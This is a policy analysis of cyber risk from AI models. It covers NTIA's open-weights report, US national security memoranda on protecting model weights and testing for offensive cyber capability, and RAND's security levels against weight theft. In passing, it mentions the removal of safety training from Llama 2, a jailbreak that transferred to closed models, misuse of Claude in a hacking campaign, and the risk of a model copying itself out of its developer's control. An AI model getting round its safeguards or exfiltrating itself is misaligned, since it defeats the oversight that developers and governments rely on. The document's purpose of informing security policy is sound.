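Open weights let attackers change the model. NTIA cited researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 13B, a Meta model, for less than $200 without losing its performance. Attackers can also fine-tune a model on their own hacking material. NTIA expected this to help most where a group attacks often enough to have plenty of data and somewhere to practise, which suggests organised groups would benefit more than amateurs. Open weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers discovered a jailbreak on Llama 2 that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude.

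Open weights give defenders privacy and control. A bank can run an open model on its own machines and use it to analyze sensitive security logs without sending them to another company. It can adapt the model to its own network, or store the weights as less precise numbers so that the model needs less computing power. Security staff who rehearse attacks also need the tools that real attackers use. NTIA's example of a defensive model, Security-BERT, detects threats but is too small to count as a dual-use foundation model, so it is only indirect evidence about larger models. NTIA also conceded that many developers do their most effective defensive research in-house.

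The cyber evidence was limited, and much of it concerned closed models. NTIA cites February 2024 work by Fang and colleagues, in which AI agents hacked websites without human feedback, as evidence about "some closed-weight" models. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and that it could not have done so if the weights had been public. But NTIA noted that this episode also suggests state hackers may use closed models even when open ones are available.

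The best example of criminals using an open model came from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that attackers had used Llama 2 on a tool for stealing employees' login details. NTIA seems to have been unsure how much weight to give this example. The main text of its report says Llama 2 "may have helped" the attackers, while an endnote says it "has already helped" them.

Other sources suggested that the marginal risk was small. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had judged in January 2024 that finding and exploiting flaws would rely on human experts in the near term, so any help from AI would go mostly to already capable attackers. Free hacking tools such as Metasploit were already online. Kapoor and colleagues added in a 2024 paper on open models that hackers may not want to spend time and money reworking methods that already work. NTIA concluded that the marginal cyber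 risk was unclear and probably varied with the kind of attack and the attacker's skill. It thought that help with phishing and other deception might be the most significant near-term risk.

### Why NTIA recommended monitoring

NTIA decided that the evidence was not enough to justify restricting open weights or to rule out ever restricting them. Immediate restrictions would have cut off research that could settle the question. NTIA also said that restrictions would make it harder for outside researchers to inspect advanced models and might drive investment and talent abroad, while foreign developers could keep publishing weights. Some commenters argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. But NTIA also rejected a hands-off policy, which would have left the government less able to understand the risks or respond to them.

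NTIA acknowledged that if the government waits for evidence, proof that a capability is dangerous might come only after someone has released a model that has it, when it is too late to take the weights back. It therefore proposed monitoring closed models. Open models tend to match them within months or years, so tests of the best closed models give officials advance notice.

Under the plan, the government would first collect evidence by encouraging audits and disclosures, or compelling them where appropriate, and by funding research. It would also keep a list of specific risks, each with indicators, thresholds and possible responses. It would then evaluate the evidence by building better benchmarks, hiring experts and measuring the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. Finally, it would act once an indicator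 had crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It could restrict the sharing of weights, allow public access only to hosted models, or intervene elsewhere, for example by improving email filters against phishing.

NTIA names no specific cyber indicator. Its worked example uses a grid that compares the expertise someone needs to build a weapon with the difficulty of buying the materials. In this example, if a person with a specialised master's degree could build one with a language model and unregulated supplies, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials.

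Only half of that grid applies to hacking. Officials could still ask how much expertise an attacker needs, but an attacker doesn't have to buy controlled materials, so officials would need another measure, such as how many steps of an attack a model completes without help or how long the targets take to install fixes. NTIA left real risk cases to subject-matter experts and admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them, a considerable weakness in a policy that relies on monitoring.

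### Judgements that later results have overtaken

NTIA limited its conclusions to the evidence of July 2024, and several of its views on cyber capability now look out of date. It suggested that foundation models might simply continue a long trend towards easier hacking tools. Mythos Preview has since flagged thousands of unknown flaws for Anthropic's partners, which looks like more than a continuation of that trend. NTIA's emphasis on phishing also looks too narrow now that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, can write complete exploits. In an endnote, NTIA wrote that AI agents could not independently perform complex or open-ended tasks. OpenAI models have since taken over UK AISI's hardened but unstaffed network.

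Later evidence also counts against the suggestion that hackers might not bother to change their methods. In the campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025, the attackers used Claude to do most of the work. But Claude is a closed model, so the case supports NTIA's observation that capable attackers may not need open weights.

Commenters gave NTIA very different estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half, Unlearn.AI estimated six months to a year, and Meta thought no general estimate was possible. UK AISI's 2026 estimate for cyber skills, four to seven months, is mostly shorter than either figure. Officials who follow NTIA's plan would therefore have less time to act than the Center for AI Policy and Unlearn.AI expected. But NTIA was right that open models would keep following closed ones, and that evidence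 of danger could arrive too late to prevent a release.

### Applying the test to a cyber-capable model

Whether releasing a model's weights meets NTIA's three conditions can change within months, as it did for Mythos Preview. In April 2026, no open-weight model matched it at writing exploits. If Anthropic had published its weights then, anyone could have run it without Anthropic's filters and monitoring, so the risk would have been greater than with closed weights. Ordinary hacking tools and smaller models could not have done the same work, and neither could any model already released. The release would have met all three conditions, and the case for restricting it would have been strong unless defenders stood to gain even more.

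If Anthropic had waited until Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, restricting Mythos Preview would have achieved little, even though the model was just as dangerous as it had been in April. Mythos Preview scored only about 1.5 percentage points higher than GLM-5.3 when Anthropic tested them on ExploitBench, so publishing it would have given attackers little improvement on that benchmark over a model they could already download.

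Estimates of marginal risk depend on what officials measure. Two models with similar scores at writing exploits may differ greatly in their ability to carry an attack through a whole network, so a comparison based on one benchmark could badly understate the risk.

The test can also let risk build up gradually. If every new open model is 10% better at writing exploits than the last, after ten releases the capability is about 2.6 times the original level. Officials who compare each model only with its predecessor might never find a reason to intervene. An absolute capability threshold would avoid this, and NTIA's plan allows for one.

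### Guarding closed weights without restricting open ones

A government can let some developers publish their weights and still want others to protect theirs. NTIA observed in 2024 that US open models were less powerful than proprietary ones, so someone who stole the best closed model would have gained a more powerful model than anyone could download. A ban on publication also deprives researchers, small companies and defenders of a model they would have used, while preventing theft does not, because the owner of a closed model never intended to publish it. Better security does cost the developer money and can slow down its work.

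NTIA's plan also works only if closed models' weights stay private, because if a thief posted them online on launch day, officials would have no time to prepare.

The export rule of January 2025 also treated open-weight and closed-weight models differently. It controlled the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Like Biden's order, it used a computing threshold as a proxy for capability, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* points out.

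A government that accepts the public release of a model with GLM-5.3's hacking skill can't consistently cite that level of skill as a reason to guard a closed model that is no better at hacking. It needs another reason, such as protecting a company's commercial secrets. Biden's 2023 order based its threshold on computing power, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have stayed above it even if anyone could download equally capable models.

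## Critical technical artifacts: the 2024 US National Security Memorandum

President Biden's 2023 order also told his staff to write a memorandum on AI and national security, which he signed on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, covers the theft of model weights and the use of AI in cyberattacks, but in separate sections. The public text never gives a model's hacking ability as a reason to protect its weights.

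### What counts as a critical technical artifact

Section 7 of the memorandum defines a critical technical artifact as information that, if held by anyone other than the developer, "would substantially lower the costs of recreating, attaining, or using the model's capabilities". It is usually specific to one model or a group of related models. Under today's methods of building AI, model weights always count, and the associated training data and code sometimes do. The memorandum adds that future methods may rely on different artifacts, so the definition would still apply if weights were no longer the most useful thing to steal.

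The memorandum doesn't explain how recreating, attaining and using a capability differ. A natural reading is that stolen training data and code help a rival recreate a model by training a new one, while stolen weights let the rival attain the capability at once. Code that runs a large model efficiently would lower the cost of using it.

The definition depends on how much money someone would save by obtaining the artifact, regardless of how dangerous the model is. Suppose two developers each spend $100 million on training, one on a model that translates contracts and the other on a model that breaks into networks. A thief would save about the same amount by copying either, so both sets of weights are critical technical artifacts. The 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model would probably cover only the second, because it poses a serious security risk.

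Section 3.2(c) uses the term a little more narrowly, for artifacts that lower the cost of "powerful AI capabilities". That presumably excludes a spam filter, but the memorandum gives no test score or amount of computing power at which a capability counts as powerful. This gap would be serious in a binding rule, but it mattered less in NSM-25, which sets no standard of protection for anyone to meet.

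General research know-how seems to fall outside the definition, since it is rarely specific to one model. Section 3.2(d) supports this reading, because it lists training techniques and algorithmic improvements separately from critical technical artifacts. Distillation is a harder case, and NSM-25 doesn't mention it. A file of a million answers from one model makes that model cheaper to recreate, so it arguably fits the definition, even though a customer can collect it without breaking into anything.

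### Why section 3.2 protects American AI

Section 3.2 begins with the judgement that foreign states "almost certainly" want to obtain American advances in AI and use them for their national security goals. It lists methods these states have used to acquire American science, including research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage. The memorandum's policy is to protect AI companies' and universities' intellectual property and infrastructure "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities".

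Officials gave the same reason in public. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced the memorandum in a speech, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024). He said competitors would love to end America's lead in AI and had repeatedly turned to theft and espionage. The accompanying fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (White House, 2024), also presents espionage as a threat to American leadership.

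The think tank CSIS argues in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that the huge sums the United States might spend on frontier models would be a poor investment if China could steal the results cheaply. It cites a 2022 break-in at the chip designer Nvidia by criminals who took information about chip designs and the login details of more than 71,000 employees. The thieves weren't a state and didn't take weights, so the case is better evidence that AI companies are vulnerable than that foreign governments steal models. The case does fit section 3.2 of the memorandum, which also covers chip design and production.

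The word "cyber" appears in section 3.2 of NSM-25 only in the phrase "advanced cyber espionage", which refers to spies hacking into AI developers. The memorandum's references to attackers using AI to hack others are all in other sections.

### How section 3.3 handles offensive cyber capability

Section 3.3 is about what models can do, whoever has them. Biden gave the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The tests were to assess whether a model could:

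- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the building and deployment of other models with these abilities.

The institute could test a model only if its developer cooperated. It would then share its results, and any suggested fixes, with the developer, the president's national security adviser and other agencies.

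The institute had to publish guidance for developers within the same 180 days. The topics included how to measure whether a model could help automate offensive cyber operations, how to prevent malicious use, and how to check that the preventive measures work.

The National Security Agency (NSA) had 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of a model's capacity to "detect, generate, and/or exacerbate offensive cyber threats". The tests had to assess how much misuse of a model could speed up attacks. In a classified setting, the NSA could compare a model with attack methods that it would not reveal to a company. But outsiders can't see the results or judge how good the tests are.

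If officials decided that a dual-use foundation model could be used to significantly harm public safety, section 3.3(e)(iv) made the institute responsible for telling the developer and passing on recommendations. The institute could have used this role to urge a developer to guard its weights better. But the section doesn't mention weights, and the developer could have ignored the advice.

Section 3.3 comes closest to addressing weight security when it instructs the Department of Energy to arrange the "rapid and secure transfer" of models to its facilities for nuclear and radiological testing. The instruction covers the government's handling of models that developers had already agreed to share.

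### Whether the two sections make one argument

Sections 3.2 and 3.3 can reasonably be read together. The opening paragraph of section 3 presents protection from foreign spies and the management of AI risks as parts of a single policy. The "powerful AI capabilities" in section 3.2 would naturally include the hacking skills covered by the testing in section 3.3. A state that steals a model to serve its national security goals might well use it for cyberattacks.

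An official came close to saying this to reporters the evening before the release. According to the White House transcript, *Background Press Call* (2024), the official said advanced AI needed protection to stop hostile armed forces and spy agencies from using it against the United States. However, the official was answering a question about export controls and went on to discuss chips and chipmaking equipment.

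The AI Safety Institute's guidance links the two subjects more closely. BABL AI's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* reports that the first draft, from 2024, included managing the risk of model theft among its objectives for preventing misuse. The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), cites section 3.3 of NSM-25 as a source of its mandate and has an appendix on cyber misuse. The institute's staff evidently saw theft as one way a dangerous model could reach people who would misuse it. But they published the first draft before Biden signed NSM-25, so it is weak evidence of what the memorandum's drafters meant.

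The text of NSM-25 weighs against reading sections 3.2 and 3.3 together. The memorandum creates a term that covers model weights but uses it only in section 3.2 and the definitions. It gives the national lead as the reason for protecting American AI. None of the protective tasks in section 3.2 depends on the results of the tests in section 3.3, so a model would get the same protection from spies regardless of how it performed on the hacking tests. NSM-25 does borrow the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which includes a clause on cyber operations, but that term appears in section 3.3 and not in section 3.2.

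Sections 4.1(f) to 4.2 deal with the government's own use of AI. They cover obstacles to sharing models with allies and the danger that rivals will manipulate government systems or extract sensitive information from them. They also gave the NSA's director 150 days to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems, the government's most sensitive networks. All of this concerns attacks on AI that the government uses, so these sections don't cite AI's cyber capability as a reason to protect model weights either.

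The public text of NSM-25 does not include the argument that hacking ability makes weights worth guarding, though nothing in it contradicts that argument. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024), a summary of the memorandum, likewise treats foreign access as the concern with critical technical artifacts, and offensive cyber operations as a subject for testing.

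The classified annex could change this conclusion. An official said on the press call that the annex mainly addresses threats from adversaries, and the public text lists countering adversaries' use of AI among the annex's subjects. The annex also sets tasks, and section 6 required agencies to report on how they had carried them out. An argument that a hostile state could attack American networks with a stolen model would fit well there, but only people with access to the annex can check whether it contains one.

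### What the memorandum ordered, and of whom

The table lists the main public tasks on protecting AI and testing its cyber capability, with deadlines counted from 24 October 2024.

| Task | Who had to do it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend changes to intelligence priorities so that agencies better detect foreign threats to US AI | National Security Council staff and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence | 22 Jan 2025 |
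| Develop classified tests of models' offensive cyber capability | NSA, with the AI Safety Institute | 21 Feb 2025 |
| Identify critical points in the AI supply chain and list the likeliest ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, with other agencies | 22 Apr 2025 |
| Seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models | AI Safety Institute | 22 Apr 2025 |
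| Publish guidance on testing for and managing risks | AI Safety Institute | 22 Apr 2025 |
| Report test findings to the president | AI Safety Institute | 21 Jul 2025, then yearly |
| Consider whether foreign investments give access to critical technical artifacts | Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States | None |
| Publish unclassified guidance on AI security weaknesses and good practice | Defense Department, Homeland Security, FBI and NSA | None |

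The supply-chain task covers more than weights. For example, a foreign agency could bribe an engineer at a data-centre company or tamper with equipment before it reaches the developer. Once the risks were listed, agencies were supposed to keep reducing them as far as the law allowed.

The investment review comes closest to restricting companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States is a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and some smaller stakes. For example, a foreign fund might offer to invest in an AI start-up in return for a board seat and access to its technical files. NSM-25 directed the committee to consider, "as appropriate", whether such a deal would expose weights or other valuable information. The R Street Institute, a think tank, called this a mechanism for banning harmful transactions. That describes the committee's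 existing powers better than Biden's instruction, which only told it what to consider. The instruction would not have affected a developer that raised all its money in the United States.

The unclassified guidance would have helped security most directly, because any developer could have read it. Biden asked for advice on known weaknesses in AI systems and on how to avoid, detect and reduce them during training and deployment. But he set no deadline and required the agencies to publish it only "where appropriate".

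NSM-25 didn't order developers to secure their weights. When a reporter asked whether the administration would turn companies' voluntary commitments into firmer obligations, an official replied that the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained that companies might welcome the government's help because, although they know far more about AI, the government knows more about foreign threats.

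Officials described this help more firmly than the public text does. Sullivan said the memorandum made threats to the AI sector a "top-tier intelligence priority" and directed agencies to give developers timely cybersecurity and counterintelligence information. The public text only orders a review of intelligence priorities, followed by recommendations, and promises "appropriate Government assistance" where necessary. The firmer instructions may be in the annex, but if they are not, Sullivan's speech and the fact sheet overstated what Biden had ordered.

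### What agencies carried out before and after January 2025

The Biden administration had less than three months to act on NSM-25. The earliest deadline in the table came two days after President Trump's inauguration. CSIS had pointed out before the election that a new president would be in office for many of the deadlines, whoever won.

Soon after the memorandum, on 20 November 2024, the AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce called TRAINS, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST (2024), the institute's parent agency, said the taskforce put into practice the government-wide approach that the memorandum had ordered. Its members included the NSA and the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024). Cybersecurity was one of its research areas. The taskforce's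 creation doesn't show how many models its members tested or what they learned.

Before Biden signed NSM-25, the institute had also secured agreements with developers to test new systems before release. A shortage of staff may have been its main constraint. CSET counted eight deliverables in NSM-25 for which the institute was wholly or partly responsible, all due within a year, and said the institute lacked significant funding and staff.

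On 15 January 2025 the institute released its second draft of the misuse guidance, with comments open until 15 March, according to NIST (2025). Five days later, Trump rescinded the 2023 order, which, like NSM-25, was a source of authority for the draft. The institute had drafted the guidance that NSM-25 required about three months before the deadline, but a new administration would decide whether to finish it.

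There is much less public evidence about section 3.2. Agencies usually keep work like the intelligence review and the list of weak points secret, so the lack of published results doesn't show that they failed to do it. Hunton's *Agencies Focus on National Security and AI Directives Pursuant to Executive Orders* reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued guidance in late 2024 on acquiring and using foundation models. But that guidance concerned AI that the government buys.

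Trump didn't cancel NSM-25 along with the 2023 order. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that soon after taking office Trump told senior officials to terminate all of Biden's measures for regulating advanced AI. Yet NSM-25 stayed in force for another 16 months. It still relied on the cancelled order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, but its definition of critical technical artifacts was its own and so was unaffected. Officials who wanted to continue the work still had formal instructions to do so, but good reason to doubt that the president wanted it.

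### The June 2026 replacement

Trump ended the uncertainty on 5 June 2026 by signing NSPM-11. Section 3(f) rescinds and replaces NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". That complaint is about how agencies use AI and gives no reason for dropping the sections on theft or cyber testing.

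NSPM-11 does not use the term "critical technical artifacts". Section 4(c) refers instead to "America's most cutting-edge AI technologies" and includes protection from "malicious distillation attacks", a method of copying that NSM-25's definition covered only arguably, if at all. NSPM-11 also contains no instruction about foreign investment, but the investment committee's powers come from statute, not from either memorandum.

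Developers still have a choice about whether to take part. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as directing agencies to guard frontier models from foreign adversaries. What section 4(c) orders is partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, or by 3 October 2026. It is more specific than NSM-25 about what the government might offer:

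- intelligence about threats, and help with vetting staff;
- joint red-team exercises;
- joint research into security measures that companies can't develop alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

Help with vetting staff could be more useful than general guidance to a developer worried about spies, since an employee with access to the weights may be able to copy them without hacking anything. But section 4(c) says only that partnerships "may" include these measures, so an agency could comply by doing much less.

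NSPM-11 doesn't carry over NSM-25's instruction to test frontier models for offensive cyber capability. Section 5(f) calls for standard testing methods, but these are for AI that national security agencies use. The public text also doesn't give offensive cyber capability as a reason to secure models. Its stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over adversaries, which is close to the reason in section 3.2 of NSM-25. Trump also ordered a new classified annex within 90 days, so outsiders again can't see all of the government's reasoning. He had addressed models' cyber capability in a separate executive order three days earlier.

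## Security levels: RAND's work on protecting weights

In May 2024, RAND described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defined each by the strongest attacker that a developer's defences should stop. Biden's 2023 order and NSM-25 did not specify which attackers developers should be able to stop. An official can use the levels to ask whether a developer meets SL3, and the developer can check its defences against a list of measures.

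The levels have no official status. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, offer them as suggestions and say they don't intend them as a standard. A later RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security rules lists four things a working system needs: capable leadership and institutions, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. If the levels were made binding, they could supply only the requirements.

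Developers and researchers make the clearest use of the levels. Google DeepMind, for instance, planned its security for some dangerous models around SL2. Among official documents, the EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to set a goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, and the 2025 US Action Plan calls for security standards for AI data centres. Neither document makes a RAND level binding.

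### How RAND built the levels

Gifts from unnamed RAND supporters paid for the study. Five of the six authors worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, worked at the security company Pattern Labs. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six information-security specialists in government. The AI company employees knew the systems well, but they also had a stake in what counts as adequate security.

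Nevo and colleagues first sorted attackers' operations into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money available.

| Operational capacity | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
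| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

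OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled senior researcher, who have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but already have access to sensitive systems. An OC4 operation has ten times the budget of an OC3 one, and it also has state powers, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5.

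The team then listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, misusing logins, breaking the access-control system, bypassing it, exploiting weaknesses specific to AI, reaching or listening in on protected networks, entering buildings, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or pressuring staff. They included a method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for non-public cases.

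For each method, experts estimated how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed against an average technology company with roughly SL1 security. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and a score of 5 means more than 80%. Every method in the recruiting-and-pressure category scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 and 5 for OC5. Defences against a method start at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1. For example, if a method scores 1 for crime syndicates and 3 for a state agency's standard operation, defences against it start at SL4.

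These scores are rough judgements rather than calculated averages, and the experts agreed much less about states than about amateurs. The report's main text lists eight methods as likely to work only for states, its summary lists about a dozen, and the published scores give nine.

The scores also date from 2024, when AI models were much worse at hacking. Using a model to take over UK AISI's simulated research company typically cost $168, which even an OC1 attacker could afford. Attackers with small budgets may therefore now achieve more than RAND assumed, at least where no human defenders are on duty. RAND also counted distillation as a way to steal a model, and gave crime syndicates a 20–40% chance of success and the most capable states 40–60%. Those odds look low if Z.ai did distil GLM 5.1 from one of Anthropic's models, though RAND warned that this score could change quickly.

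### Stopping a criminal gang and stopping a state

Suppose a gang of ten skilled hackers with $1 million and six months bribes an engineer at a developer to help steal a model. SL2 would offer little protection, because RAND (2024) did not include insiders among the threats SL2 should stop. At SL3, the engineer can use the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person, and staff and automated tools watch for unusual activity. The gang could hack the engineer's laptop instead, but it would meet the same obstacles, because the laptop has no more access than the engineer does.

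A state agency with 100 people may know of software flaws that nobody else has found, so the developer can no longer rely on software alone to prevent copying. SL4 therefore puts critical protections into hardware. If the theft is one of the state's top priorities, the agency can also tamper with equipment before delivery or spend years placing a recruit in the company. SL5 therefore requires the developer to distrust most suppliers and supervise everyone who comes near the weights.

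| | SL3: crime syndicates and insiders | SL4: a state's standard operations | SL5: a state's top-priority operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Software that limits copying | Limits on output built into hardware | Completely isolated network |
| Buildings | Guards or locks at all times, with sweeps for hidden devices | No devices near the weights; a log of every entry | Supervision of everyone, with rigorous device inspections |
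| Suppliers | Security to match the developer's own | Only approved software | In-house or extremely reliable sources only |
| Staff | Programme to detect insider threats | Occasional integrity tests | Personal protection for key people |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

The hardware limit on output takes advantage of the size of the weights. If they fill two terabytes and the hardware lets only one megabyte per second leave the protected system, copying them all would take two million seconds, or about 23 days, during which the security team might notice. The system could still send out 200 written answers a second if each were five kilobytes. A popular service may need many more than that, which could help explain why the experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it was extremely useful and barely affected normal work, while others thought it was ineffective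 and would do severe harm.

Under SL3, researchers could no longer open the weights freely or copy them to another machine for a quick experiment, and they would sometimes have to wait for approval. Some experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thought developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations, including insider-threat programmes and better-protected access to weights, within about a year if they prioritised them.

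The SL5 measures, meant to stop the most capable attackers, might take about five years to develop and install. They would also change daily work much more than those at lower levels. For example, an engineer couldn't plug an outside device into an SL5 system to find a fault, even during a critical failure. RAND is also more cautious about how well SL5 would work. It says an SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations.

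### How much of RAND's case is about cyberattacks

RAND says very little about using stolen models for cyberattacks. In the introduction, it says AI could be misused in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology. It then gives two reasons to secure frontier models, intellectual property and national security, but doesn't say what a thief might do with the weights. Its later references to "cyber" operations are to attacks on the developer.

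*Securing AI Model Weights* lists biotechnology, national security and commercial interests in its introduction as reasons to protect weights, besides cybersecurity. The security levels work the same way for each reason, because they depend on who might steal a model, not on what the model can do.

RAND leaves the choice of level to others. It suggests considering what the model can do, whether that threatens national security or competitiveness, and whether people can get comparable capabilities elsewhere. The last question resembles NTIA's marginal-risk test. A government could therefore use the levels to make the cyber argument, for example by requiring SL4 for any model that can break into a defended network. But it would itself have to set the threshold and supply the evidence of hacking ability.

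### The SL5 standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues of the SL5 Task Force published draft requirements for RAND's top level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The task force is a non-profit founded in March 2025 that draws on security staff from AI developers, data-centre companies and government. The first version of the standard, dated March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and specialised hardware. The group wrote it as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US federal catalogue of security controls, so that organisations already using the catalogue can see what is new.

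The developer would train models and do research on an "air-gapped" network, which has no connection to outside networks. The weights would be kept on this network in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, which run only code the developer has tested and approved. A physical limit on outgoing data would hold even if every other defence failed. Anyone moving a larger file would have to carry it out on an encrypted device. AI models would run research experiments outside the enclaves, where they couldn't read the weights directly.

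The limit on data transfer could stop developers from training one model across several sites, because the sites have to exchange far more data than it allows. The draft suggests that the sites might instead exchange updates once a day on physical devices, but it calls this speculative. Buildings would have to follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold secret material. Staff would need the highest of five grades of vetting to enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even then they could not be there alone.

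The hardware for confidential computing isn't ready either. RAND's experts strongly supported this approach, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor for some of this protection, and that commercial designs generally don't try to stop physical attacks. The task force also doesn't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data.

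The draft's threat model centres on a developer that is close to automating AI research, and cyberattacks with a stolen model are again not the main concern. The draft argues that such a developer's model may be worth more as an in-house researcher than as a product, and that rival states would have strong reasons to steal or sabotage it. It also mentions the danger that a model might copy itself out of the developer's control, though this version has no measures specifically against that. Each developer decides which of its models need this protection. The draft calls these "covered models", which are not the same as the "covered frontier models" in the June 2026 executive order.

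### Why know-how is harder to contain

Even a developer that guards its weights perfectly could have the research methods behind them stolen. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted RAND's framework to cover this risk. They identified 44 ways to steal research know-how and set out five insight security levels, matched to RAND's five kinds of attacker. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A rival that steals a few good ideas could therefore save a great deal of money and time.

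Limits on outgoing data cannot stop a researcher from explaining a useful training trick in conversation, which also affects who can steal know-how. Experts in the 2024 study gave amateurs little chance of reaching weights by recruiting or pressuring staff, but participants in the 2026 study rated human methods as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

The main defence is to divide up the information so that few people know a complete method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the two lowest levels need little more than good ordinary practice. At the two highest, researchers might face limits on where they travel and whom they talk to, and companies might need government help. The know-how levels add to weight security rather than replacing it, because someone with the weights can work out some of the methods behind them. A developer can still choose a different level for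 each, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for know-how.

### Whether SL5 can protect a model in daily use

SL5 may be unattainable for a model that customers use every day, because SL5 depends on isolation and the weights have to run on machines that receive requests from the internet. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that SL5 was not yet possible. Some of its experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others considered SL3 enough against every attacker.

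Sella Nevo, who led the 2024 study, replies in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the United States should prepare for SL5 now without using it everywhere. Nevo proposes small government-backed sites that would run finished models but not train them. Engineers could test security measures there, and the sites could house a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The SL5 Task Force has a similar plan. It hopes that by 2028 or 2029, developers will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

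A site that only runs finished models may be possible sooner. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, developers could build one today with proven technology, including devices that let data travel in only one direction. But these sites would have limited connections, fixed software and strict entry rules, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and trials.

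This answers the objection for some uses but not for a public chatbot. Isolating one copy also does little to protect the weights if the developer keeps another copy on less secure machines for its customers, because a thief will go after the less secure copy. High security is most practical before release, when only the developer and perhaps a few government testers need the model. For a model with strong hacking skills, that is also when theft would give an attacker the longest lead over defenders.

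### What level developers reach today

The speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, notes that developers don't publicly state which level they meet, then gives a personal estimate. The speaker also says that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' laptops, though developers are likely to end this practice. A developer that allowed it would not meet even SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers.

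In 2024, RAND listed eight urgent measures that frontier developers had not fully put in place. Several of them, including insider-threat programmes and multiple layers of defence, are part of SL3. This suggests that developers in general had not fully reached SL3, although some may have been close.

In 2025, Nevo examined what developers had promised to do as their models became more dangerous. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security, which would not stop crime syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. A company's actual security may be better than what it promises. Nevo also concluded that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority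 state operation.

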